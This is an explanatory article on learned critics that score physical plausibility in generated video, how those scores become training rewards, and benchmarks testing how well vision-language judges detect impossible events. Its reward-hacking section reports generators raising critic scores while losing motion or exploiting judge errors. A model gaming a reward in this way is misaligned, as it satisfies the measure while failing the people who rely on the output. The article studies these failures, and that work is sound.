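# Learned critics of physical plausibility in video, and what models learn when rewarded by them

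## What the critics are and how their scores become rewards

Video generators are models that turn a written prompt, an image or a few earlier frames into new footage, and some of that footage shows events that could not happen. For example, a red ball might roll across a table, pass behind a cardboard screen and never come out the other side, even though every frame is sharp, the motion is smooth and the shadows fall where they should. A learned critic of physical plausibility is a model that takes in a clip and returns a score for how physically possible it is. Developers use these scores to rank generators, to pick the best of several clips and to train models. In training, the score becomes a reward, and the generator, or the controller of a robot, is adjusted to raise it. But the critic may respond to the sharpness and smoothness rather than the missing ball, and then a model trained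 on its scores will learn those qualities instead of physical plausibility.

The ball clip is hard to fault because no single frame in it is wrong. Early frames show a ball on a table, late frames show a table and a screen, and any of them could be a photograph. Neighbouring frames are also consistent, since the ball slides out of sight gradually. The error lies in the relation between moments that are seconds apart, and finding it takes some record of an object that is no longer in the picture. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as characteristic of current generators, whose footage is photorealistic and coherent even though objects reappear in impossible places or go straight through barriers. Objects that stay in view can also move wrongly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out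 that a ball may be clearly visible and tracked by software without a break, yet still follow a path that gravity would not allow. Sharpness, smoothness and stillness are surface cues, meaning features that go with plausibility in the data but are not part of the physics.

The difference matters most when a generator serves as a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, often given an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that a generator may produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it does not preserve causal structure and hidden state (such as the ball behind the screen). If the ball is missing from the predicted future, a robot using that prediction will plan as if the ball does not exist.

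### The physical principles

Object permanence means that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight. Continuity means that an object moves without jumps in space or time. Solidity means that two objects cannot occupy the same place or pass through each other. Causal order means that later events happen because of earlier ones. For example, a struck ball moves after the blow and because of it.

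Permanence, continuity and solidity come from research on infants. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) uses them to test models but warns that they overlap. For example, when a ball rolls behind a screen, the clip breaks permanence if the ball never comes out, and continuity if it vanishes at the left edge and appears at the right edge an instant later. If there is a wall behind the screen and the ball still comes out on the far side, the clip breaks solidity.

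Researchers who study infants show them a possible event and an impossible one and time how long they look at each. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to models. In one of its scenes, a silver ball rolls down a path and must change course if it hits a brick obstacle, but otherwise must roll on. The same undisturbed roll is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so the ball's motion alone isn't enough to judge the clip. Two clips that differ only in whether one physical event is possible are called a matched pair. Matched pairs separate physics from surface cues more cleanly than any other test.

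*YoCausal* (2026) uses a simple test of causal order, which is to play real videos backwards. A reversed clip has the same frames, just as sharp and each as similar to its neighbour, but effects come before their causes. Longer causal chains are harder to check. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, consider cascades in which one collision sets off another. Each event in a cascade may look fine by itself even when the causal links between events are missing.

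### The critics

A vision-language model (VLM) judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Gemini, that takes frames of the clip and a written question and answers in text. It learned from many kinds of images, video and text but wasn't trained specifically for this job, so the prompt has to explain the task. Bordes and colleagues told their judges that the footage came from a simulator, instructed them to disregard the quality of the simulation, and asked for a yes or a no. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) turns such answers into a reward by asking three VLMs 4 to 12 questions about each scene and taking a majority vote.

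A judge can also give an explanation with its score, but the explanation may describe something that isn't in the video. In an example from *Physion-Eval* (2026), human experts noticed that a piece of ice sprayed water for no visible reason and grew as it melted. Gemini 3.1 Pro faulted the same clip for a shadow that did not exist. A test that checked only the model's yes-or-no verdict would presumably have counted that answer as correct.

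A video reward model learned its scores from people. It takes in a clip, usually with the prompt, and returns a number or several. The usual training data are pairs of clips with a note of which one a person preferred, and the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

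where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices.

A reward model trained on human preferences reflects physics only as far as physics influenced the raters' choices. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train generators after the initial stage, describes a widely used reward model with separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text, but none for physics. The survey also reports that the human data are biased, because annotators tend to favour a slow clip without visible artefacts when two clips differ a lot in how much they move. For some newer reward models, raters judge physics directly. The one in *WorldPhy* (2026), built for robot videos,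 takes the starting image, the instruction and the clip as input, then gives a reason followed by a score of 0 or 1 for each of six physical dimensions. It tended to miss subtle violations during training, so its developers gave the annotated violations extra weight.

A prediction-error critic needs no human ratings. It takes the first frames of a video clip and predicts the features of the next frames, where features are the compressed description a network computes from an image. It then compares its prediction with the features of the actual frames, and a large mismatch counts as surprise. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2 for this, a network from Meta that learned from video by filling in hidden regions. A network that has learned how real scenes continue should predict possible events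 better than impossible ones. However, surprise also depends on how predictable a scene is, so aizable mismatch can come from a possible event such as a balloon popping, while an empty room is very easy to predict.

Unlike all of these, a measured reward is calculated by a fixed formula from tracked positions, velocities or other quantities. Gao and colleagues use such measurements as a benchmark. In one example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at the height it started from should rise to exactly a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers, so the score can depend on how far the ratio of height to range departs from 1/4. Launch speed, gravity and the scale of the picture all cancel out, so both lengths can be measured in pixels. The survey by Li and colleagues describes NewtonRewards, which trains models by rewarding motion that fits Newton's laws. It uses optical flow, an estimate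 of how each part of the image moves between frames, as a stand-in for velocity.

The formula doesn't use human judgments, but the tools that locate the ball are often learned networks, which can lose track of it. The formula also checks only the quantity it contains, so it wouldn't detect a ball changing colour while following a perfect arc.

### From a score to a changed model

The gentlest way to use a critic leaves the generator alone. In best-of-N selection the generator makes N clips for the same prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Yuan and colleagues write down what this does to the clips that come out. If $p(x)$ is the generator's own probability of producing clip $x$, and $F(r(x))$ is the share of its clips that score no higher than $x$, then selection draws from

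$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,\big[F(r(x))\big]^{N-1}.$$

With N at 16, the number they use, a clip with the median score keeps a weight of $0.5^{15}$, about one in 33,000, against a weight of 1 for the highest-scoring clip the generator can make. This strongly favors high-scoring clips, but only among those the generator already produces. If the ball comes out in none of the 16 clips, the critic has no good clip to select.

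Training moves the generator itself. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the data are pairs of clips for the same prompt, a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, and training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a clip, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison with that copy counts. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser. Most video generators work by removing noise step by step, and the probability of a finished clip is intractable for them, so developers substitute quantities from the denoising steps. DPO's formula contains no reward model, but a critic has often already chosen the winners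 and losers. One method in the survey by Li and colleagues makes several videos per prompt, scores them automatically for visual quality and agreement with the text, and takes winners and losers from the ranking. When the score ranks a pair wrongly, the generator is trained to favor the worse video.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning and uses the scores directly. The policy, meaning the model in training, produces a group of clips for one prompt, and the critic scores each. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, give the quantity that drives the update, the advantage of clip $i$:

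$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

the clip's reward minus the mean of the group, divided by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose the prompt asks for a ball that rolls behind a screen and out again, and four clips receive 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages come to +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the steps that led to the positive clips more probable and the others less so. Now let the 0.7 belong to the one clip in which the ball does what it should, and the 0.9 to a crisp clip in which the ball stops short of the screen. The correct clip still gains, but the update pushes three times as hard towards the ball that stops.

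Dividing by the group's standard deviation lets a critic that can barely tell the clips apart affect training as much as one that separates them widely. Scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57, for example, yield the same four advantages as scores spaced ten times as far apart. Near-ties have less effect in two other versions of the formula. The one in Li and colleagues' survey subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, and the one described in *GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

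The reward often combines several scores. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) trains a video model with six reward models at once, for visual quality, agreement with the text, dynamic degree (how much the picture moves), coherence of motion, human movement and physical plausibility. The plausibility reward measures whether the objects in a task stay present, keep their place in the scene and fit the intended course of the task. This is closer to a test of object permanence and continuity than of Newtonian mechanics.

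### Reward hacking, and two kinds of accuracy

Reward hacking means exploiting the critic's errors to raise the reward instead of achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward may keep rising as optimisation continues while people's preference for the outputs levels off and then falls. This happens in best-of-N selection as well as in reinforcement learning.

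Video models trained on rewards often lose movement. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained a small open generator, Wan2.1-1.3B, against a frozen reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the dynamic degree, a measure of movement, fell from 68 to 28. Fu and colleagues trained the same generator on a reward that judges single frames and saw the dynamic degree drop from 48.6 to 4.9; a reward meant for motion quality also rose as movement fell. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), a video editing model lost 61% of its motion during reward-guided training, while its agreement with the text improved. This failure is hard for a plausibility critic to catch because a still scene breaks no law of physics.

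Training a model against a learned critic does not always lead to reward hacking. In the animation work with three voting VLMs, people checked outputs from successive stages of training and largely agreed with the VLMs. The policy wrote code for animations, and the reward was based on many specific questions, which probably left less to exploit.

A critic's accuracy on ordinary videos is how well it tells possible from impossible in real footage, simulations and the normal output of generators. Its accuracy under optimisation is how well it does this on videos from a model that is being trained to score well with it. High accuracy on ordinary videos does not guarantee accuracy under optimisation, because training pushes the model towards clips on which the critic errs, however rare they were at the start. Su and colleagues attribute the problem with a fixed reward model less to inaccuracy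 than to a lack of supervision on the kind of video that optimisation creates.

Their figures partly support this. The mean score for generated samples rose from 0.666 to 0.781, while the mean score for real ones barely changed, from 0.551 to 0.540, so a check on real video alone would have missed the change. But the critic already scored generated samples above real ones before the training began, which suggests some ordinary inaccuracy too.

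How much each kind of accuracy matters depends on how the critic is used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a theoretical paper on language models, proves that a reward model which ranks every pair of outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, but shows that accuracy does not play the same role in every training method. Real critics make ranking errors, but best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, so a test on ordinary generated videos is still informative about the clips the critic will score. DPO and GRPO change the generator, so its clips drift away from those used in the test.

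Measuring either kind of accuracy takes a yardstick other than the critic's own score, and researchers have three:

- Ask a judge, human or machine, whether the clip obeys physics.
- Compare the clip with a real recording of the same experiment, as *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) does.
- Measure a quantity in the clip, such as the period of a pendulum, and check it against the law.

A machine judge has its own gaps in physical understanding. Gao and colleagues note that a comparison with a recording depends on the quality of the recording and on how well the two videos line up. Measurement has so far mostly covered mechanics, and it doesn't verify any property it doesn't measure.

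## Controlled tests of whether vision-language models see impossible events

Violation-of-expectation tests, which come from infant research, pair each possible clip with an impossible one that has the same sharpness and lighting. A judge that calls every clip possible, or that goes by sharpness or lighting, is therefore right half the time. Researchers time how long infants look, but they ask a VLM for a verdict on each clip. Any accuracy above 50% has to come from whatever differs between the clips in a pair.

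The possible and impossible clips should differ only in their physics, which is hard to arrange. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the first IntPhys benchmark to remove a shortcut in its rendering. A judge could also score well by flagging a kind of motion that appears only in the impossible clips. IntPhys 2 avoids this with scenes like the one with the silver ball and the brick obstacle.

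### IntPhys 2 and the meaning of its scores

IntPhys 2 tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, which means that an object keeps its shape, colour and other properties. When Bordes and colleagues released it in June 2025, most models scored about 50%, while people were almost perfect. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, which ranks models on three physics benchmarks, the test includes 344 held-out clips with moving cameras and complex backgrounds, and only Meta has the answers. Developers therefore can't train a model on those answers, even by accident.

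The Center for AI Safety introduced its AI Dashboard in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The organisation runs the leading models through the same tests, including IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics. The reported IntPhys 2 scores in November 2026 were 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon. The claim that VLMs can't tell possible events from impossible ones is therefore out of date, though these two still get about one answer in four wrong.

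The newsletter does not give the scoring rule for the physics test, and the rule matters. A test can ask for a yes or a no on each clip, or it can ask which clip in a pair is the possible one. Suppose a judge forms an internal plausibility score for each clip, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and possible clips score higher than impossible ones by $d$ on average. If the judge says yes above the midpoint, the two accuracies are

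$$\text{single clips: } \Phi(d/2), \qquad \text{pairs: } \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 77.4% on single clips implies a $d$ of about 1.5, and the same judge would then order 86% of pairs correctly. If a test gave credit only when both verdicts in a pair were right, that judge would score 60%.

This calculation assumes that errors on the two clips are independent, which they probably aren't. Odd lighting, for example, might lower the plausibility score of both clips. That effect cancels out when the clips are compared, but in a yes-or-no test it can turn a correct yes into a no. A judge with many such errors would order more than 86% of pairs correctly and get fewer than 60% of them fully right. The comparison figure is more relevant to training, because best-of-N selection and GRPO both compare clips made for the same prompt. But those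 clips differ in many ways besides their physics, so less of the error cancels out than in a matched pair.

### Violations that show only in a comparison

A viewer can usually point to the moment when something goes wrong in an IntPhys 2 clip, but some violations have no such moment. A single block sliding down a ramp looks fine at almost any speed, because the viewer doesn't know how rough the ramp is. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two objects in each scene. Two blocks of the same material but different mass that start together on identical slopes must arrive together, because their acceleration, $g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$, depends on gravity, the angle and the friction but not on mass. A clip in which one block arrives first breaks the laws of mechanics, even if each block would look natural on its own.

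Their benchmark has 529 scenes, made from 401 real recordings and edited versions of them. It covers free fall, bouncing, friction, rolling, projectiles, collisions, springs and pendulums. For six of these, the law says that two quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ must be equal, and the consistency score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

A ball dropped from four times the height of another should take twice as long to fall, because fall time grows with the square root of height. If the higher ball takes 30 frames in a generated clip and the lower ball takes 20, the ratio of heights is 4 and the squared ratio of times is 2.25. The score is 1 minus the difference between these ratios divided by their sum, or $1 - 1.75/6.25 = 0.72$. Zooming in scales both heights equally and slow motion scales both times equally, so neither changes the score. For projectiles and collisions, the score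 depends only on which object travels farther.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave six video generators the first frame of each scene and a written prompt. Alibaba's open Wan2.2-14B had the highest average score, 0.419, followed by Google's Omni at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. The smaller Wan model and two versions of Nvidia's Cosmos-2.5 scored between 0.148 and 0.205. Real recordings scored from 0.88 to 0.98 on the six phenomena with an equality, so tracking errors explain little of the gap. The formula is fairly lenient, as the example of the balls shows, but clips score zero if the objects don't move in roughly the expected direction. The low averages therefore partly reflect blocks that never slide and balls that hover, and don't necessarily mean that the timing in other clips is wildly wrong.

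All six generators score around 0.8 on VBench, a benchmark that mostly measures visual quality. A critic that scored videos by visual quality would therefore rate the generators about equally, even though on Principia the best is almost three times as consistent as the worst.

To test VLM judges, Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a physics simulator to render clips that break these laws. Such clips can't be filmed, and generated ones often contain visual glitches that a judge could use to identify them. In these "anti-physics" clips, a hollow cylinder beats a solid one down a ramp, a long pendulum swings faster than a short one, or a light weight stretches a spring further than a heavy one. The judge watches the whole video and answers PASS or FAIL. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, overall and for four of the phenomena.

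| Judge | Overall | Springs | Friction | Pendulums | Rolling cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 62.6 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 84.3 | 49.8 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 4B | 54.1 | 53.5 | 64.2 | 55.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 50.0 | 58.7 | 46.7 | 57.9 | 42.7 |

Only Gemini 3 Flash was clearly above chance, and in both families the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Both Gemini models did well on springs, perhaps because the heavier block should hang lower, which is visible in a single frame. Rolling cylinders require the judge to compare two arrival times and know that the solid cylinder should arrive first. The prompt includes the instruction to "check rolling dynamics" but not the rule, so a wrong answer may reflect missing knowledge of mechanics as well as poor perception.

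Gemini 3 Flash's score may slightly overstate its ability. Every violation is a rendered clip, while some of the correct clips are real recordings, so a judge could raise its score by marking any clip that looks rendered as a violation. Thozhiyoor and colleagues didn't test any OpenAI or Anthropic models, or Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini-4 Argon, which Google has released since. Their result shows that a judge released in 2026 can miss this kind of violation, but not how well the newest models would do.

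### Finding the object and the moment

*PhysicalRealismBench-U*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, requires the judge to also name the object that breaks physical rules and the frames in which it does so, because a correct yes or no may be a lucky guess. Reka rendered 600 matched pairs of clips and used a program to insert a single violation into one clip of each pair: an object appears or vanishes, changes shape, passes through another, hovers, or starts to move without a cause. Each object has a number, and a counter in the corner shows the frame. Another 100 clips check for false alarms by showing objects that pass behind something and come out again normally.

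The judge answers a separate question about each of the six kinds of violation. The correct answer is yes for only 600 of the 7,800 questions, so a judge that always answered no would be right 92% of the time. Reka therefore uses the F1 score, which combines the share of reported violations that are correct with the share of actual violations found, and is zero for a judge that never reports a violation. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 60.1%, and the weakest scored 14%. Scores were substantially higher when Reka did not check the object and frames the judge gave, which suggests that many correct reports came from models that had not clearly identified what happened.

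Reka then looked for the causes, starting with whether the models see every frame. When each of a video's 120 frames showed a random number, Gemini 3.1 Pro read 72% of the numbers correctly and Qwen3.5-plus read none. Both read all of them when they received the same frames as separate images. Gemini also got every number right in a video where the numbers ran in order, which means it was filling in the ones it hadn't read. A judge that does this can miss an object that jumps or flickers for one frame, and may describe smooth motion that the video doesn't show.

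Where an object vanishes also affects the verdict. When an object vanishes near the edge of the frame, the models often miss the violation and report that it "left the scene", even if it was standing still or moving too slowly to have got out. They appear to assume that objects near the edge leave, when they should compare the object's speed with its distance from the edge.

The models do much better when they don't have to extract the motion from the video. Reka gave them each object's coordinates in every frame as text. On clips where an object starts to move without a cause, this raised the F1 score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 141%, and several other models also improved a lot. The coordinates describe only what is already visible in the video, so these models seem to have learned that objects don't start moving by themselves, but often fail to detect when one does.

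### Reversed, reordered and blank video

Playing real footage backwards creates matched pairs without a simulator. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, took three-second clips of everyday scenes from an earlier study of human vision. They left out back-and-forth movement, which looks natural in both directions, and kept 212 clips of events such as falls, explosions and people cutting or assembling objects. Playing each clip forwards and backwards gave 424 videos. People identified the direction correctly 89.2% of the time.

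Gemini 2.5 Pro with a small reasoning budget scored highest among the models, at 61.1%. GPT-4.1 reached 60.1% and GPT-5 56.1%. Most models were strongly biased towards answering "forward". GPT-4o gave that answer for 87% of the clips, and one open model gave it for all of them. People have this bias too, but it is much weaker on clips like these. More reasoning slightly lowered Gemini's score and strengthened GPT-5's bias towards "forward".

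Frame skipping can't explain these results, because GPT-4.1 scored 60.6% with all 30 frames per second and 60.1% with only four. Matta and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on up to 5,000 examples of forward and reversed clips, which made the answers more balanced but left accuracy at about 50%. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model built for physical reasoning, had already trained on about 30,000 forward and reversed pairs. It reportedly scored 60% on Nvidia's own test of this skill but only 52.1% here, with a bias towards "backward" that may have come from the many reversed clips in its training. It probably learned something specific to those clips rather than a general sense of which events can't run in reverse.

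All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors. The newer scores on IntPhys 2 suggest that the successors would do better on the same test, but a model could get better at detecting vanishing objects without learning to notice a reversed fall.

One explanation for the bias towards "forward" is that the models recognise the event and then describe how it normally goes. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (T V, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of this. In one reversed clip, a candle grows back, but the model describes it melting. To measure this tendency, the researchers asked models about the order of steps in cooking videos, with questions whose wording suggested the usual order. They kept the questions the same but changed the video to one with the steps in a different order, a black screen, or something unrelated.

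People scored at least 94.9% in every version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.1% on the reordered videos and 72.4% on the unrelated ones, so it clearly did use the pictures. But with a black screen, where the right answer was that the video didn't show the steps, it scored 9.3% and otherwise mostly described cooking. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored between 14.9% and 19.2% on all three. Across all the models tested, 56% to 70% of the errors were answers that gave the usual order, compared with 2.6% for people.

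The same research also tested models on ordinary videos that had been altered. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 91.3% of the changes to the picture, such as an inserted object or a shifted colour, but only 30.6% of the changes in time, such as shuffled frames or a few missing seconds. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 19.3% of the changes to the picture and the 72-billion-parameter version detected 56.2%, but both detected only about 3% of the changes in time. A larger model from this family would therefore be a better critic of how a video looks, but not of what happens in it.

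Text can mislead the models more directly. T V and colleagues showed them a video along with a false statement about it attributed to an expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9% of these statements, and every other model rejected fewer than half. This matters for critics because many receive the generator's prompt with the clip. If the prompt says that the ball comes out from behind the screen, a judge that relies more on text than on the video may report that it did, even if it didn't. Bordes and colleagues gave their judges no such description.

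These failures have at least two causes. T V and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find out which facts about a video that activity contained. Some information, such as whether the camera was panning or zooming, was barely present at any stage. Other information was present when the model first processed the images but had faded by the last layers, where expectations about the event dominated. Better prompts or training might recover information that fades, but not information the model never encoded. Reka's test with written coordinates is consistent with information being lost between the picture and the reasoning, but it doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

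A newer result suggests that models still rely heavily on recognising familiar things. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested Gemini-4 Argon on matching sounds to videos. With real recordings, it identified the material that matched a sound 79.0% of the time. On rendered pairs that were identical except for the material, it scored 58.5%. People stayed above 90% on both. The researchers hypothesise that the model relies on how familiar objects usually sound instead of working out the material from the video and audio. Its score may also have dropped because the rendered clips looked or sounded unfamiliar. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes, from more than 3,300 questions with numerical answers, that VLMs relied more on remembered facts about the world than on the video and text they were given.

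### From rendered clips to generated ones

Across these tests, VLMs do best when a single frame shows the violation, as with a spring stretched too little or an object that has changed colour. They do worst when they have to compare different moments, as with two arrival times, a jump that lasts one frame, or a fall that runs backwards. Results on IntPhys 2 fall in between, and the newest models have improved most clearly on that test. A VLM judge could therefore catch a ball that turns into a cube but miss one that never comes out from behind a screen.

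Accuracy on rendered clips may not carry over to generated video, where it could be higher or lower. A generated ball that passes through a wall often smears or changes shape. A judge that can't detect the collision may still detect the smear, so it could score better on generated clips than on clean simulations. That advantage would shrink as generators learned to avoid smears. Simulated scenes can also be unfairly hard. Reka found that VLMs described objects on plain, untextured ground as floating, and had to add realistic surfaces and backgrounds before the test worked.

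Reka's clips also contain at most one violation, which starts at a known frame, whereas a generated clip may contain several that develop gradually, and it has no matching correct version. How often a judge's flags are correct depends on the share of clips that are impossible. If a judge flags 80% of impossible clips and 20% of possible ones, 80% of its flags are correct when half the clips are impossible, but fewer than a third are correct when only one clip in ten is impossible.

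Rendered tests are still useful for predicting what a generator might learn from a judge, because they reveal errors the judge makes consistently across clips. For example, a judge that accepts any disappearance near the edge of the frame gives the highest score to a clip in which an object drifts to the edge and vanishes. If a generator produces even a few such clips, training on that judge's scores would make them more common.

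## How far general-purpose judges agree with people about generated videos

Researchers ask people to watch generated videos, then measure how often the verdicts of VLM judges match theirs. This comparison needs people because generated videos come with no record of any violations, whereas in a rendered test the program that inserts a violation also records it.

### Expert annotations of generated clips

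*Physion-Eval*, from March 2026, is one of the most detailed records of human judgments of generated videos. It started with 2,486 real videos of physical events: 1,734 third-person videos and 752 first-person videos of people working in kitchens. Given the opening frame and a caption of each video, five generators (Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and Veo 3.1 Fast) produced 12,718 clips.

After six training sessions, ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees then looked for faults. Two of them worked on each clip independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. For every fault they recorded the time to a tenth of a second, a category, a severity from 1 to 5 and a written explanation. They wrote 10,990 explanations and found at least one fault in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person clips. Kling 2.5 had the lowest share of faulty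 third-person clips, 73.8%, and the open model Wan 2.2 had the lowest share of faulty first-person clips, 83.5%.

Not all of these faults violate the laws of mechanics. One of the most common is flicker, where an object's texture or fine detail changes abruptly between frames. A judge could notice it without knowing anything about gravity or solidity. Failures of object permanence, where objects appear, vanish or turn into something else, were also common in the first-person clips.

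### Untrained viewers against ten judges

A separate test compared 16 untrained viewers with ten VLM judges. The researchers sampled 1,500 of the source videos, kept the 1,121 whose generated versions had clear faults, and mixed faulty clips with an equal number of real ones. Viewers and judges had to say whether each clip looked physically realistic. The score is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

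$$J = \text{share of real clips called realistic} - \text{share of faulty clips called realistic}.$$

Suppose a viewer accepts 90 of 100 real clips and 45 of 100 faulty ones. The viewer's J is 90% − 45% = 45%. A judge that accepts 98 real clips and 90 faulty ones has a J of only 8%, although it is right about nearly every real clip. With equal numbers of real and faulty clips, accuracy is $(1+J)/2$, so the viewer would be right 72.5% of the time and the judge 54%.

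The viewers' J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% on third-person clips, depending on the generator, and from 48.4% to 61.8% on first-person clips. The best judges reached 19.1% on third-person clips and 9.8% on first-person clips. People were right 62% to 69% of the time on third-person clips, compared with at most 60% for the judges, and 74% to 81% of the time on first-person clips, compared with at most 55%.

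The judges' main error was accepting faulty clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips and more than 90% of the faulty first-person ones. A judge that accepts 90% of faulty clips can't have a J above 10%, even if it accepts every real clip.

A judge can also score well on J without assessing physics. This test counts every real clip as realistic and every generated clip as faulty, so a judge that recognised generated footage by its texture would get a perfect score. The low scores show that these judges mostly failed to use either physics or texture to tell the clips apart.

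Sampling more frames didn't help much. On third-person clips from Kling 2.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro's J fell from 13.7% at one frame per second to 8.1% at ten. On first-person clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, it went from 3.7% to 4.1%, peaking at 5.6% at five frames per second. GPT-5.2 stayed below 4% with 12, 24 or 48 frames. Skipped frames, which Reka found to be a problem, therefore can't fully explain the low scores. Extended reasoning changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by at most about two percentage points. The researchers suggest that reasoning happens largely in language and can't recover a brief visual cue that the model never picked up.

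These ten judges are no longer the newest, and the work on RoboJudge and WorldPhy tests more recent ones.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

J doesn't depend on why a judge rejects a clip, so the researchers also asked the judges when each fault occurred and what it was, and compared some of the answers with the experts' notes. Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly called two clips unrealistic but identified different faults from the experts. In one clip, a hydraulic press crushes two basketballs. The experts placed the fault between 2.7 and 5.8 seconds, when the balls shatter into pieces. Gemini placed it between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and described balls that liquefy or flatten into thin sheets. In the other clip, a kitchen drawer closes by itself at 4.1 seconds. Gemini reported problems only in the first 2.3 seconds and described flickering textures on the kitchen surfaces.

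Some of these comparisons may underrate Gemini. In a clip of a frozen cucumber under a press, the experts noted that the cucumber divides into four equal sections. Gemini wrote that it turns instantly into diced pieces, which sounds like the same fault, but the researchers counted this as unsupported by the video. They published only a handful of examples, so the frequency of such errors is unknown.

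A judge's reason for a verdict matters when the verdict is used as a reward. If the judge rejects the drawer clip because of the flicker, a generator can raise its score by removing the flicker, even if the drawer still closes by itself.

### A separate list of criteria for each judge

Some of the judges' disagreement with people may come from the criteria they are given. In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (June 2026) tested this with 16 VLMs from eight model families. They used clips from VideoPhy-2, a benchmark in which people rate the physical common sense of generated videos from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the people rank the clips in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

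Each judge first described, in its own words, the physics errors it saw in 200 clips. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grouped the descriptions into a short list of criteria, and the judge scored every clip from 0 to 5 on each criterion. A regression then predicted the human ratings from those scores. This exposed criteria that carried no information or duplicated one another, and errors that no criterion covered. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the list, the judge scored the clips again, and this repeated until no edit helped.

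A list can match human ratings without separating one kind of error from another, if the judge's general impression of a clip colours every score. Cao and colleagues therefore selected lists by

$$\rho_{\text{all}} + (\rho_{\text{all}} - \rho_{\text{mean}}),$$

where $\rho_{\text{all}}$ is the correlation with human ratings when the regression uses every criterion, and $\rho_{\text{mean}}$ is the correlation when it uses only their average. With correlations of 0.40 and 0.35, for example, a list would score 0.45. If all its criteria measured the same impression, the bracket would add nothing.

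On 100 held-out clips, the mean correlation rose from 0.239 when every judge used four broad domains of physics as criteria to 0.315 when they used the individual lists. All 16 judges improved. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, went from 0.346 to 0.484. Its scores still account for less than a quarter of the variation in the human ranking, and the average judge's account for about a tenth. Some of the gain may also come from matching the habits of these raters, because the editing model was given their ratings and the held-out clips came from the same benchmark.

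Extended reasoning helped more here than in *Physion-Eval*. With the refined lists, reasoning improved the scores of four of the five models that Cao and colleagues tested with and without it. The score of ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 0.308 to 0.422, but that of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Omni fell from 0.319 to 0.291.

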